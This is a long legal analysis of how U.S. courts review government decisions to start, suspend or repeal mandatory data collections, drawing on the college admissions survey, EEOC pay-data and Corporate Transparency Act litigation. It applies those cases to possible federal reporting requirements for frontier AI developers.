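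Saylor wrote that if the president gives no reason for a decision, the agency carrying it out must give one. Defenders of the survey can fairly object that presidents are entitled to want things quickly, since voters elect them to set priorities and an official cannot put off a lawful order because a longer schedule would be better. But Saylor asked for very little, and a plausible link between the 120 days and some real event might have been enough.

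Like the cryptocurrency order, the ruling is one district judge's preliminary decision, so it has limited weight as precedent. The government also did not dispute that dropping the usual process was a change of position, which an agency has to explain. An agency that has never surveyed AI developers has no usual process to drop, so that part of the states' argument would not apply to it. But it would still have to consider obvious alternatives and answer significant comments.

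The states also had to show irreparable harm, and Saylor relied on the disruption to their universities and the risk of penalties. Under the president's memorandum, the secretary "shall" take remedial action against colleges that send late, incomplete or inaccurate data, although the department's regulations make penalties discretionary. A large AI developer would have trouble showing that a few hundred hours of paperwork caused serious disruption. It would have a stronger case if the president had ordered penalties for honest mistakes.

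### When Congress gives the choice to the president personally

The government has more freedom when a statute lets the president make the decision and requires the agency to follow it. In *Trump v. Orr* (2025), the Supreme Court let the State Department require passports to show the holder's sex at birth while a lawsuit continued. The passport statute has the Secretary of State issue passports "under such rules as the President shall designate and prescribe". The Court thought the department was unlikely to have acted arbitrarily by following rules that Congress required it to follow.

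Saylor adopted another district judge's reading of *Orr*, under which the exception applies where a statute both expressly gives the president discretion and requires the agency to follow the president's directions. The education statute does neither, because it assigns data collection to NCES.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act meets the first condition because it entitles the president to obtain information that is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". A government lawyer could argue that a court cannot fault the Commerce Department for using questions and a deadline that the president personally chose.

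The second condition is harder to meet because Section 705 does not mention the Commerce Department or tell any agency to follow presidential rules. The government could reply that an agency using power delegated by a president must obey the president, but that duty would come from the delegating executive order, not from Congress. Section 705's condition on scope and purpose also suggests that Congress wanted the government to use the power with some care.

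A court applying Saylor's version of the test would therefore probably not exempt a section 705 survey. The Supreme Court might read its own exception more broadly, because *Orr* was a short emergency order that did not set a general test.

Even a broad exception would protect only the president's own decisions. In his 2023 AI order, Biden chose the subjects for reporting, but the Commerce Department worked out the schedule and many of the questions. A developer could challenge the department's choices as arbitrary. It could also argue that the demand exceeded section 705, lacked PRA clearance or violated the Constitution.

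The president might try to avoid review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) by signing the letters to developers personally. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency under the APA, so a court could not review the president's own decision for arbitrariness under that law. But if the Commerce Department then wrote follow-up questions or decided that an answer was incomplete, a developer could try to challenge those steps.

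Among the other statutes that could support AI reports, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the closest to the passport law because it lets the president act "under such regulations as he may prescribe". Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act and the vehicle safety law give the authority to an agency, so the exception would not help the government under those laws.

### Who the injunctions protect

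On April 3, Saylor barred the department from enforcing the survey's deadline against the 17 states and their public colleges. The states had not asked for a broader order. The government warned that colleges might destroy their records while the case continued, so he ordered the states to keep those records.

Six college associations and six individual colleges then joined the lawsuit. On April 24, Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Motion of Intervenors for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2026) extended the protection to them, adding about 178 institutions. It covered colleges that had already finished the survey, including Ohio State and Texas A&M, as well as Yale and Notre Dame, which had submitted nothing. Excluding the colleges that had finished would have left those that had tried hardest to comply the most exposed to penalties.

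The associations also wanted him to suspend the survey nationwide. One way to do that is a universal injunction, which stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, even people who have not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such injunctions, but it expressly left open whether the APA lets courts cancel an agency's action for everyone.

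Section 705 of the APA, which is unrelated to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, lets a court stay, or postpone, an agency's action during a lawsuit. The government argued that such a stay, like an injunction after *CASA*, could protect only the parties. Saylor disagreed. The APA lets courts "set aside" unlawful agency action at the end of a case, and he agreed with appeals courts that treat a stay as a temporary version of that remedy.

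He then decided not to use the power because he had not made a final ruling and more than 2,000 four-year colleges had not asked for help. Some of them might have been confident in their data and content to report. He also cited Justice Gorsuch's warning that a single judge should think twice before deciding the rights of people nationwide.

A frontier developer that wants protection should therefore join the lawsuit or belong to an association that does. In a small industry, an injunction limited to those parties could have almost the same effect as a nationwide stay. If a survey went to 15 developers and a trade group representing 12 of them won an injunction, the government could compel only the other three to answer.

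The three developers left out would have a better argument for a nationwide stay than the colleges had. Saylor thought exempting some colleges from the survey gave them no competitive advantage over the rest. AI companies compete more directly, so a developer that had to hand over test results while its rivals did not could claim a disadvantage, especially if the government planned to publish those results.

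A final judgment can go further than a preliminary injunction. The National Law Review's *Federal Court Strikes Down Mass Termination of Education Grants Tied to DEI* reports that in September 2026 the federal court in Massachusetts canceled in full an Education Department directive on ending grants linked to diversity programs. The department had issued the directive after two executive orders. Eight states brought the case, but the court did not limit its ruling to them. A court that blocks a survey only for the plaintiffs in the first month could still cancel the whole survey in its final judgment.

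### What has happened since April

The department has asked Saylor to leave the survey in place and send the matter back to it so that it can add to its explanation. The states replied that more explanation could not fix the procedural faults, according to Hunton's *Massachusetts and Other States Sued the U.S. Department of Education*, which gives July 21 as the hearing date. *Feds Granted More Time To Defend College Data Ask* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that in August a judge in Massachusetts gave the administration a chance to explain why it had moved so fast. No appeal, final judgment or revised survey appears to have followed, although a new filing could easily have gone unreported.

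The department may struggle to use this opportunity. In a 2020 case about immigration policy, the Supreme Court held that when a court sends a decision back, the agency may explain its original reasons more fully but must make a new decision if it wants to rely on new ones. If NCES chose 120 days only because the president told it to, it has no original reason to expand on.

The rush probably also harmed the data. In a survey about ACTS by the Urban Institute and the Association for Institutional Research, only 17% of the 596 responding institutions had all seven years of undergraduate data, and 87% said ambiguous definitions had made the work harder (Alonso 2026, *Institutions Outline Challenges Collecting ACTS Data*). About two-thirds had spent at least the 200 hours the department had predicted. The respondents had just completed a burdensome form and had reason to complain, but commenters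 had predicted the same problems before ACTS opened.

The same problems would make capability reports much less useful. If one developer counts a cyberattack as successful only when its model completes every step without help, and another also counts attacks that needed human hints, the government cannot compare their scores. An expert panel could have agreed on a definition of success before anyone answered.

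### When the stated reason is not the real one

An agency can also lose in court because it gives a false reason. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution and the census statute allowed a citizenship question on the census. Five justices also thought that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had weighed the evidence reasonably, even though the Census Bureau had recommended getting the information from existing government records. But Chief Justice Roberts joined the four liberal justices to rule against Ross, because Ross's stated reason for the question, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, appeared to be "contrived".

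The evidence came from the Commerce Department's own files. Ross had started working to add the question soon after taking office, and there was no sign he was thinking about voting rights. His staff first tried to get other officials, including some at the Department of Homeland Security, to request it. When that failed, Ross approached the attorney general, and Commerce officials helped shape the Justice Department's eventual request. The Justice Department then showed little interest in whether other data would serve its purpose better. The Court sent the decision back, and the administration dropped the question because the forms had to be printed and it had run out of time.

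Under the Court's ruling, a secretary may take office with a policy already in mind and may have political reasons as well as the stated one. Judges normally review only the record the agency presents, and they need strong evidence of bad faith before they consider evidence outside it. Challenges of this kind therefore rarely succeed.

The admissions survey did not have this problem because NCES announced in its first notice that it might use the data to decide which colleges to investigate. The states could object to that purpose but could not call it hidden. If officials want capability reports partly to investigate developers, they should also say so from the start. The Commerce Department would be in serious legal trouble if it called a questionnaire an industrial study while its emails showed that officials wanted to punish a company for criticizing the president.

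### A worked case: capability reports in 120 days

Suppose Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act. On February 1, 2027, the president gives the Commerce Department 120 days, until June 1, to send 15 frontier developers a mandatory questionnaire about dangerous capabilities. The department relies on section 705 of the Act and has no emergency that would justify skipping ordinary clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

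The two comment periods take at least 90 days, leaving 30 for everything else. The department could just about meet the deadline.

| Date | Step | What the department should put in its file |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Publish the full questionnaire for 60 days of comment | The reason for the deadline, the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and notes from trying the questions on three developers |
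| April 20 | First comment period closes | All comments received |
| April 30 | Publish responses, send the revised questionnaire to OMB and open 30 more days of comment | Reasons for accepting or rejecting each significant suggestion, the PRA certification and a staffing plan |
| June 1 | OMB approves and the department sends the questionnaire | OMB's approval and control number |
| July 1 | Answers due | A record of any extensions and the reasons for them |

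The schedule has almost no slack, because OMB could lawfully take until June 29 to decide, and ten days would not be enough to answer thousands of comments. The president should therefore let the secretary extend the deadline for good reason. Otherwise, the department would be tempted to tell commenters, as NCES did, that it had no time for their ideas.

The reason for the deadline matters most. Suppose the War Department must decide in August which AI models to allow in new weapons software, and CAISI has tested only some of them. The Commerce Department could explain that it needs answers by July to analyze them before that decision. This would justify the date and connect the questionnaire to the defense supply chain, as section 705 requires. If officials cannot find such a reason, they should ask the White House for more time before they publish anything.

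The department would then have to deal with the comments on their merits. These invented responses show the difference.

| Comment | Response likely to fail | Response likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Run a pilot first | The president's deadline makes a pilot infeasible | A full pilot would delay answers until after the August decision. We tried the questions on three developers and rewrote two that they had understood differently |
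| "Dangerous capability" is unclear | Developers can call our help desk | The form now names each test and defines a successful result |
| We did not keep old results | We are confident that developers can supply them | We ask only about models now on sale, and "not kept" is an acceptable answer |
| CAISI already has our results | The order covers every developer | With a developer's permission, we will use CAISI's copy and ask only about other tests |
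| You lack the staff to read this | We are confident in our capacity | We have assigned six analysts. If we lose any of them, we will analyze the cyber results first |

The department would have to do what these responses promised. If it were losing technical staff, it should say so and explain how the remaining employees would manage. It should also keep its discretion over penalties, so that a developer is not prosecuted for an honest mistake about an ambiguous question.

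With this record, the department would have a good chance of defeating a claim that it had acted arbitrarily. It could still lose if a court decided that section 705 does not cover questions about dangerous capabilities, because the department needs statutory authority however well it explains its decision.

The department would also need a careful record if it had to take a developer to court for refusing to answer. In November 2026, a different federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's lawsuit seeking five years of Harvard's admissions records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data* (2026), the government had not shown that, before suing, it took the required steps of telling Harvard that it had failed to comply and determining that Harvard would not comply voluntarily. The judge did not decide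 whether Harvard might have to hand over the data. Section 705 has different preconditions, on the inquiry's scope and on existing data, and the Commerce Department should be ready to prove that it met them before it sent the questionnaire.

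## How courts review a decision to stop collecting data

The APA applies to stopping a data collection as well as to starting one, so an administration can lose in court over either. In the college survey case, the plaintiffs were the institutions that had to fill in the form. When an agency drops a form, the companies that had to file it rarely object, so any lawsuit has to come from people who wanted the data.

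An administration can stop a reporting duty in four ways without Congress. The table applies each one to a hypothetical Commerce Department rule that requires quarterly reports on training runs.

| Method | Example | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The department tells developers not to file while it reconsiders the rule | Yes. The department needs legal authority to suspend the duty and a reasoned explanation |
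| Repeal by rule | The department cancels the rule after notice and comment | Yes. The department must explain the change and cannot repeal a duty that a statute itself imposes |
| Exemption | The department keeps the rule but excuses every American developer | Yes. The main issue is whether the statute allows such a broad exemption |
| Non-enforcement | The department keeps the rule but announces that it will not penalize anyone | Usually not |

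### The suspension of pay-data reports

Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has required large employers to report how many people they employ by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. In 2010 it began planning to collect pay data too. It commissioned an outside study and a pilot, took two rounds of comments and held a public hearing. The new part of the form asked for earnings and hours worked, sorted into 12 pay bands for each of ten job categories. The EEOC estimated that this would take each employer an extra 3.4 hours. OMB approved the form for three years on September 29, 2016, and the first pay reports were due on March 31, 2018.

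On August 29, 2017, seven months into President Trump's first term, OMB suspended the pay reports. Neomi Rao, who ran its regulatory office, wrote in a short memorandum that the EEOC had posted technical specifications for uploading the data after OMB approved the form. She said the public had not been able to comment on the specifications, which "may have changed" the burden on employers. She added that parts of the collection lacked practical utility, were unnecessarily burdensome and did not adequately protect privacy.

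The National Women's Law Center and the Labor Council for Latin American Advancement sued in November 2017. Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them on March 4, 2019, in *National Women's Law Center v. Office of Management and Budget*.

The government argued that the court could not yet review the suspension because OMB was still reconsidering the form, and the APA generally allows review only of final actions. Chutkan agreed that merely reopening a question is not a final action. But the suspension had an immediate legal effect, because it freed employers from a duty that a court could have enforced. She relied on a 2017 appeals court decision about a methane rule, which treated an order delaying a compliance date as equivalent to amending or revoking the rule. An agency therefore cannot avoid review by calling a suspension temporary, and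 this one had already lasted a year and a half.

OMB then lost under its own regulations because it could not show that circumstances had changed or that the burden estimate was materially wrong. The EEOC had announced in July 2016 that it would post the specifications as soon as OMB approved the form. The specifications explained how to format a spreadsheet and did not change what employers had to report. For earlier versions of the form, OMB had also let the EEOC submit specifications after approval.

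OMB had no better evidence that the burden estimate was wrong. Rao had written only that it "may" have changed, and nothing in the record showed that OMB had analyzed whether it had. Perhaps as few as 2% of employers were likely to upload their data this way, and no employer was required to.

The missing explanation also made the suspension arbitrary under the APA. Less than a year earlier, OMB had approved the form after finding that the data would be useful, the burden was reasonable and privacy was adequately protected. Rao reversed all three findings without explaining why. The government's lawyers tried to justify the reversal by citing four letters from critics of the form, but Rao's memorandum did not mention the letters, and one of them did not discuss the specifications. The only documented analysis came from the EEOC's staff, who had concluded in April 2017 that the specifications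 were "not a new requirement".

Chutkan did not hold that OMB had to keep the pay reports. If OMB had tested the specifications and found that they tripled employers' costs, it would have had a much stronger case. A careful record at the start would similarly protect an AI reporting program, because any administration that suspended it would have to address the earlier findings.

### How long the victory lasted

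Chutkan vacated the suspension, which put OMB's approval back into effect. But an approval only permits an agency to collect data. The EEOC opened its next round of reporting without requesting pay data, so the plaintiffs went back to court.

On April 25, 2019, Chutkan issued a second order, *National Women's Law Center v. Office of Management and Budget* (2019), which required the EEOC to collect two years of pay data. The agency had to finish by September 30, 2019, unless it chose to collect one of the two years in 2020, and it had to report its progress to the court every 21 days. It could not stop collecting until the response rate reached the average of the previous four years. Chutkan also ruled that the suspension had paused the three-year approval for 553 days, so the approval would expire on April 5, 2021.

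In September 2019, the EEOC announced that it would not continue the pay reports after those two years because the burden on employers outweighed the data's unproven value. The extended approval would have let the agency collect more, but neither that approval nor the April order required it to.

The district court accepted in February 2020 that the EEOC had finished collecting the data, and an appeals court dismissed the government's appeal as moot that June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Women's Law Center v. OMB*. The government then asked the district court to erase its rulings, but the court refused in 2022 because the government had complied voluntarily. Courts can therefore still cite the rulings as precedent, but no appeals court has endorsed them and they do not bind other judges.

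The plaintiffs litigated for more than two years to obtain two years of data, and their win was secure only until OMB's approval of the form expired. Yale Journal on Regulation's *"Equal Pay for Equal Work" & Overturning Close to "Midnight" Actions* points out that OMB could have reconsidered the form then and would probably have had more freedom to reject it. OMB would still have needed reasons, and a collection that had run smoothly and proved useful would have been harder to drop.

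A federal AI survey would have the same weakness. If an administration suspended the survey in its first year, a lawsuit might restore it for a while, but the agency could then let the approval lapse. Supporters who want reports to continue after that need a statute that requires them.

### Who can sue to keep a collection alive

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court ruling would probably remedy. A company that must complete a new form can usually show injury from the cost of completing it, but standing is harder to establish for someone who wanted to read the answers.

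One route is informational standing, which lets people sue when they are denied information that a statute requires someone to disclose to them. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court let voters sue over campaign-finance information that they claimed federal law made public. The pay-data plaintiffs could not use this route because no statute entitled them to the data.

They succeeded instead by showing, in sworn statements from both groups, that the suspension had harmed their work as organizations. The Women's Law Center explained how industry-wide pay figures would help its published research on pay gaps and its representation of workers in discrimination cases. After the suspension, its staff spent time urging employers to audit their own pay and drafting model state laws to replace the federal reports. The Labor Council had moved staff away from preparing materials on trade policy and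 was considering an expensive survey of workers.

The plaintiffs also had to show that they would have received the data if OMB had not intervened. The EEOC planned to keep each employer's report confidential and could choose whether to publish combined figures. Judge Chutkan relied on a 2016 statement, which the EEOC had never withdrawn, that the agency "expects to periodically publish reports" using those figures. Without that statement, the case might well have failed.

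The same plaintiffs would have a harder time establishing standing today. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court denied standing to medical groups that had spent money opposing the FDA's looser rules on an abortion drug, holding that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". This weakens the part of Chutkan's reasoning that relied on diverted staff time. The argument that the government cut off information the groups used in their daily work has a better chance, because the Court still recognizes direct interference with an organization's core activities as an injury. But before that decision, one appeals court judge questioned whether losing information should count as an injury when the plaintiff has no legal right to it.

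Standing would be even harder to establish for confidential AI reports. A university group that studies AI risk would never have seen a developer's confidential answers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so it could not identify any information it would lose if the reports stopped. The Commerce Department could promise to publish totals, as the EEOC did. But with at most 15 developers reporting, even totals might reveal one company's figures, so the department might publish very little.

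The best plaintiffs would be people entitled to see or use the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, these could include state attorneys general, who may receive incident reports. Representative Moran's bill exempts every submission from public-records requests, so it is hard to think of anyone outside the federal government who could clearly show standing under it.

Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the agency to publish a yearly summary of, for example, the number of incidents of each type. Researchers and journalists would then have a statutory right to some information, and could sue if the agency stopped collecting the data needed for the summary. The FRONTIER Act's annual summary goes only to Congress and the president, which gives the public a much weaker claim.

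### The Corporate Transparency Act in the courts

The Corporate Transparency Act is a harder test than the pay-data form because Congress, not an agency, required the reports. Congress enacted it in January 2021 as part of a defense bill, overriding President Trump's veto. The Act requires companies to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury Department office, so that criminals cannot hide behind shell companies. Reporting began in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

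Opponents first tried to have the courts strike the Act down. In March 2024, a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass it, but blocked enforcement only against the plaintiffs. A Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide on December 3, 2024, four weeks before most companies had to file. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, an appeals court restored the filing duty on December 23, and a different panel of the same court lifted it on December 26. In January 2025, the Supreme Court put the Texas injunction on hold, and by late February the duty was back in effect.

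The main appellate ruling came in the Alabama case. On December 16, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit reversed the judge's decision and held that the Act "facially regulates economic activity", according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). Congress could therefore pass it under the commerce power. The court also rejected the claim that the reports were an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

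The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026. That leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it. Other challenges are still pending. Even so, the ruling further supports Congress's power to require AI incident reports.

### Exempting almost everyone

By the time the government won that appeal, it had excused nearly every company from reporting. In early March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American citizens, domestic companies or their owners. Later that month, it turned the announcement into law through FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). This interim final rule, which took effect before the public commented on it, exempted all companies formed in the United States and let foreign companies leave out their American owners.

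The Treasury made the exemptions permanent in August 2026. The final version, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), widened them slightly, for example by excusing companies from naming the Americans who had filed their formation papers. The states now suing over the rules say the number of companies covered fell from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000.

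The Act exempts 23 kinds of company, including banks and large operating businesses, and lets the Treasury exempt any other "entity or class of entities". The Treasury must first determine that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to national security and law enforcement. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree in writing.

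The Treasury's best argument is that this clause sets no limit on the size of a class. In its final rule, the Treasury concluded that the reports cost law-abiding small businesses billions of dollars a year and that "indiscriminate collection" would not give investigators highly valuable information. Even after *Loper Bright*, a court must respect a choice that Congress left to an agency.

Critics reply that Congress could not have meant the last item in a list of exceptions to cancel the general rule. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* raises three objections to the interim rule. First, courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only things similar to the specific items before it, and ordinary small companies have little in common with banks. Second, the change may be important enough to need clear authorization from Congress under the major questions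 doctrine. Third, the interim rule contradicts Congress's findings about why the government needed the information.

The Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *MCI v. AT&T* supports the critics. A statute required long-distance telephone companies to file their rates and let the Federal Communications Commission "modify" that duty. The Commission made filing optional for every company except AT&T, which had most of the market. The Court held 5–3 that a power to modify allowed only moderate changes, and that making filing optional removed a central part of the law. The Treasury's power to exempt a whole class is broader than a power to modify, so the precedent doesn't settle the matter. But the Commission's rule still covered the dominant company, while the Treasury's rule leaves less than 0.1% of companies covered. The states probably have the better argument on authority.

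The states may also win by arguing that the Treasury did not adequately explain its decision. According to Land Line, the Treasury acknowledged in the interim rule that ending domestic reports could lead to illegal activity and said it had considered this, but the states argue that it never explained how. They add that a foreign company can now avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary.

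### The lawsuits over the ownership database

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on October 27, 2026. In November, the top prosecutors of Hennepin County, Minnesota, and Pima County, Arizona, sued separately in Washington, D.C. The ownership database was never public, but state and local investigators can access it with a court's permission. The prosecutors can therefore argue that the Treasury is taking away evidence the law allows them to use, such as the names behind a shell company suspected of wage theft. A state agency with a legal right to see AI incident reports could make a similar argument.

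FinCEN plans to delete about 15 million reports that American companies have already filed. It intends to finish by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The states challenging the exemptions argue that the deletion would violate federal recordkeeping rules, and they want the court to stop it while the case continues. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. A court that cancels the exemptions in 2028 could make companies report again, but it could not recover deleted files. An AI reporting law should therefore require the government to keep reports for a minimum period, because a record of how models behaved in 2026 might be impossible to recreate.

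Domestic companies do not have to report for now, but that could change more easily than the Treasury's word "permanently" implies. A group of states that wanted the Supreme Court to take the Alabama case warned that the whole Act "could spring back to life" under a new administration, according to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*. Congress could settle the matter by changing the statute, but Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) considers that unlikely before the current Congress ends in January.

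No court has yet decided whether an agency can use an exemption clause to nullify a mandate this completely. Until one does, drafters of an AI law would be wise to let the agency exempt individual developers for stated reasons, but not whole classes of them. A few exemptions would matter a great deal in an industry with only 15 reporting companies.

### Repealing greenhouse-gas reports

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is trying to end most of its greenhouse-gas reporting through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. About 8,200 large emitters must report each year (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025, the agency proposed ending this requirement for 46 categories of emitters and suppliers, starting with emissions from 2025.

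EPA's legal argument is that the Clean Air Act allows it to collect greenhouse gas reports but does not require most of them. The exception is oil and gas, where the statute ties emissions reports to a fee on methane. Congress has postponed that fee, which will now first apply to emissions in 2034, so EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* would suspend most oil and gas reports until then and end those for local gas distribution. In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) also argues that the program has no material impact on the agency's core work.

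Opponents can reply that Congress, in a spending law for 2008, told EPA to create the program and require reports from all sectors of the economy. EPA can reasonably answer that it did create the program and that spending instructions normally last only one year, so its case on authority is much stronger than the Treasury's. EPA will have more difficulty explaining why data it collected for more than a decade have become useless. People who rely on the published figures would also have a better claim to standing than anyone could have over confidential AI reports.

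In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30. EPA expected to finish the repeal by then, but it had not done so by about July, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. The 2025 reports came due on October 30 unless EPA completed the repeal or moved the deadline again before that date.

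An AI reporting rule under section 705 would be about as easy to repeal, because that statute also allows the government to collect reports without requiring it to. NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order in 2025 under a similarly permissive law. A new administration would have to give a sensible explanation for the repeal, and the process would take perhaps a year or more. Developers would still have to file reports during that time.

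### When the government stops enforcing

An administration that does not want to wait can announce that it will not punish violations. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and money, and that it does not coerce anyone when it declines to act.

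The presumption has exceptions. Congress can limit an agency's discretion by setting out when it must enforce a law. The Court also left open whether courts can review a general policy so extreme that the agency is effectively abandoning its legal responsibilities. Some courts are more willing to review a general policy than a decision about one company, particularly if the policy rests on an interpretation of the law.

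A plaintiff challenging a decision to stop collecting data also needs standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that two states could not challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants, because a plaintiff normally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. The Court suggested that a complete refusal to enforce a statute might be different.

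In March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not penalize any domestic company, which covered almost everyone subject to the Corporate Transparency Act. A challenger would have had a serious argument that this was abandonment, but the Treasury replaced the announcement with the interim rule within weeks. The rule exposed the Treasury's decision to much fuller review. It also removed the companies' duty to report, which an announcement could not do.

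Companies must still report even if an administration stops enforcing the requirement, and the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, and an administration announces in 2027 that it will not enforce incident reporting. A developer conceals a break-in for 100 days that year. A new administration could sue in 2029 for the bill's full daily penalties, up to $100 million. The developer would argue that it had relied on an official promise, and a judge might well reduce or refuse the penalty, but a cautious company would probably keep reporting. State attorneys general could also sue under the bill without waiting for a change of president, which gives companies another reason to report.

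## What executive orders can create and undo

A president can revoke an executive order without giving reasons, so a reporting duty that depends on an order can end on the day a new president takes office. Courts can usually require an agency to give reasons for suspending or repealing a reporting duty.

### How a president issues and revokes an order

An executive order usually starts as a draft in an agency or the White House. Under a 1962 order, OMB reviews the draft and the attorney general checks its form and legality. The president then signs it, and the Office of the Federal Register publishes it. The public gets no chance to comment. A president can skip the internal review, because only an executive order requires it.

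A president revokes an order by signing a new one that names it. Courts cannot review the revocation for arbitrariness under the APA, because the president is not an agency. No wording in an order can stop a later president from revoking it, because the order draws its force from powers that the Constitution or a statute gives to the office. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, for example, gives its discretion to whoever is president at the time.

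However, orders do not lapse when a president leaves. President Obama's 2012 order still gives the Commerce Department the power to use section 705, because neither Trump nor Biden revoked it. Trump signed the order on checking foreign cloud customers on the last full day of his first term, in 2021, and Biden's Commerce Department relied on it to propose a rule three years later.

### What ended with the 2023 AI order

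Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This immediately ended the order's instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs, computing clusters and safety tests. The order itself had placed no duty on companies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying primarily to the government. Section 705 required companies to answer the department's survey, and the revocation did not affect that section. The department could still lawfully have sent a new questionnaire, but it was no longer instructed to.

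The mandatory survey was almost a year old when the order was revoked. The revocation could not undo the disclosures companies had already made, and section 705 still protects the confidentiality of their answers. The department does not appear to have said what it did with the answers or whether it ever asked for more.

The proposed reporting rule had no legal force because the department had not finalized it. On the day of the revocation, Trump told agencies not to issue new rules until his appointees had reviewed them. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. A future administration could revive the proposal but would be wise to take new comments, since the old ones date from October 2024 and concern models that developers have since replaced.

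A final rule would have outlived the order, because its authority would have come from section 705. To repeal it, the department would have had to propose the repeal, take comments and explain its reasons. But Congress could have canceled the rule much faster. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, and senators can't filibuster. If an agency finishes a rule late in one Congress, the next Congress gets a new chance to cancel it. In early 2025, that new chance covered rules finished since August 2024. The department had published its proposal only in September, so any final rule would have been covered.

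Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025, although they might not have spent time canceling a rule that covered at most 15 companies. If they had canceled it, the department could not have issued a substantially similar rule later without a new law, which would have left supporters of reporting worse off than they are now.

Another Biden rule, the AI diffusion rule, did survive the change of president, at least formally. Published on January 15, 2025, it restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some closed models. On May 13, two days before some of its requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security called Biden's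 AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in the announcement.

A formal repeal was supposed to follow the announcement. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the diffusion rule, but it withdrew the draft in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026). Ten months after the announcement, the rule therefore still seems to have been on the books, though nobody was enforcing it.

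### The order of June 2026

Trump issued Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", in response to Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find weaknesses in software. Section 3 deals with frontier models.

It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

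Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will use it early to protect critical infrastructure. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on October 31 and to the public on December 15, the government could have access from October 1, 75 days before the public.

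Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but the clause does not limit their powers under other laws, which the order preserves elsewhere. The clause also does not mention reporting, and it would not prevent Trump from signing a new order that required capability reports under section 705.

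The order gives developers little legal protection. It calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property safeguards but states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its own agreement with the government, the federal Trade Secrets Act or a claim for compensation.

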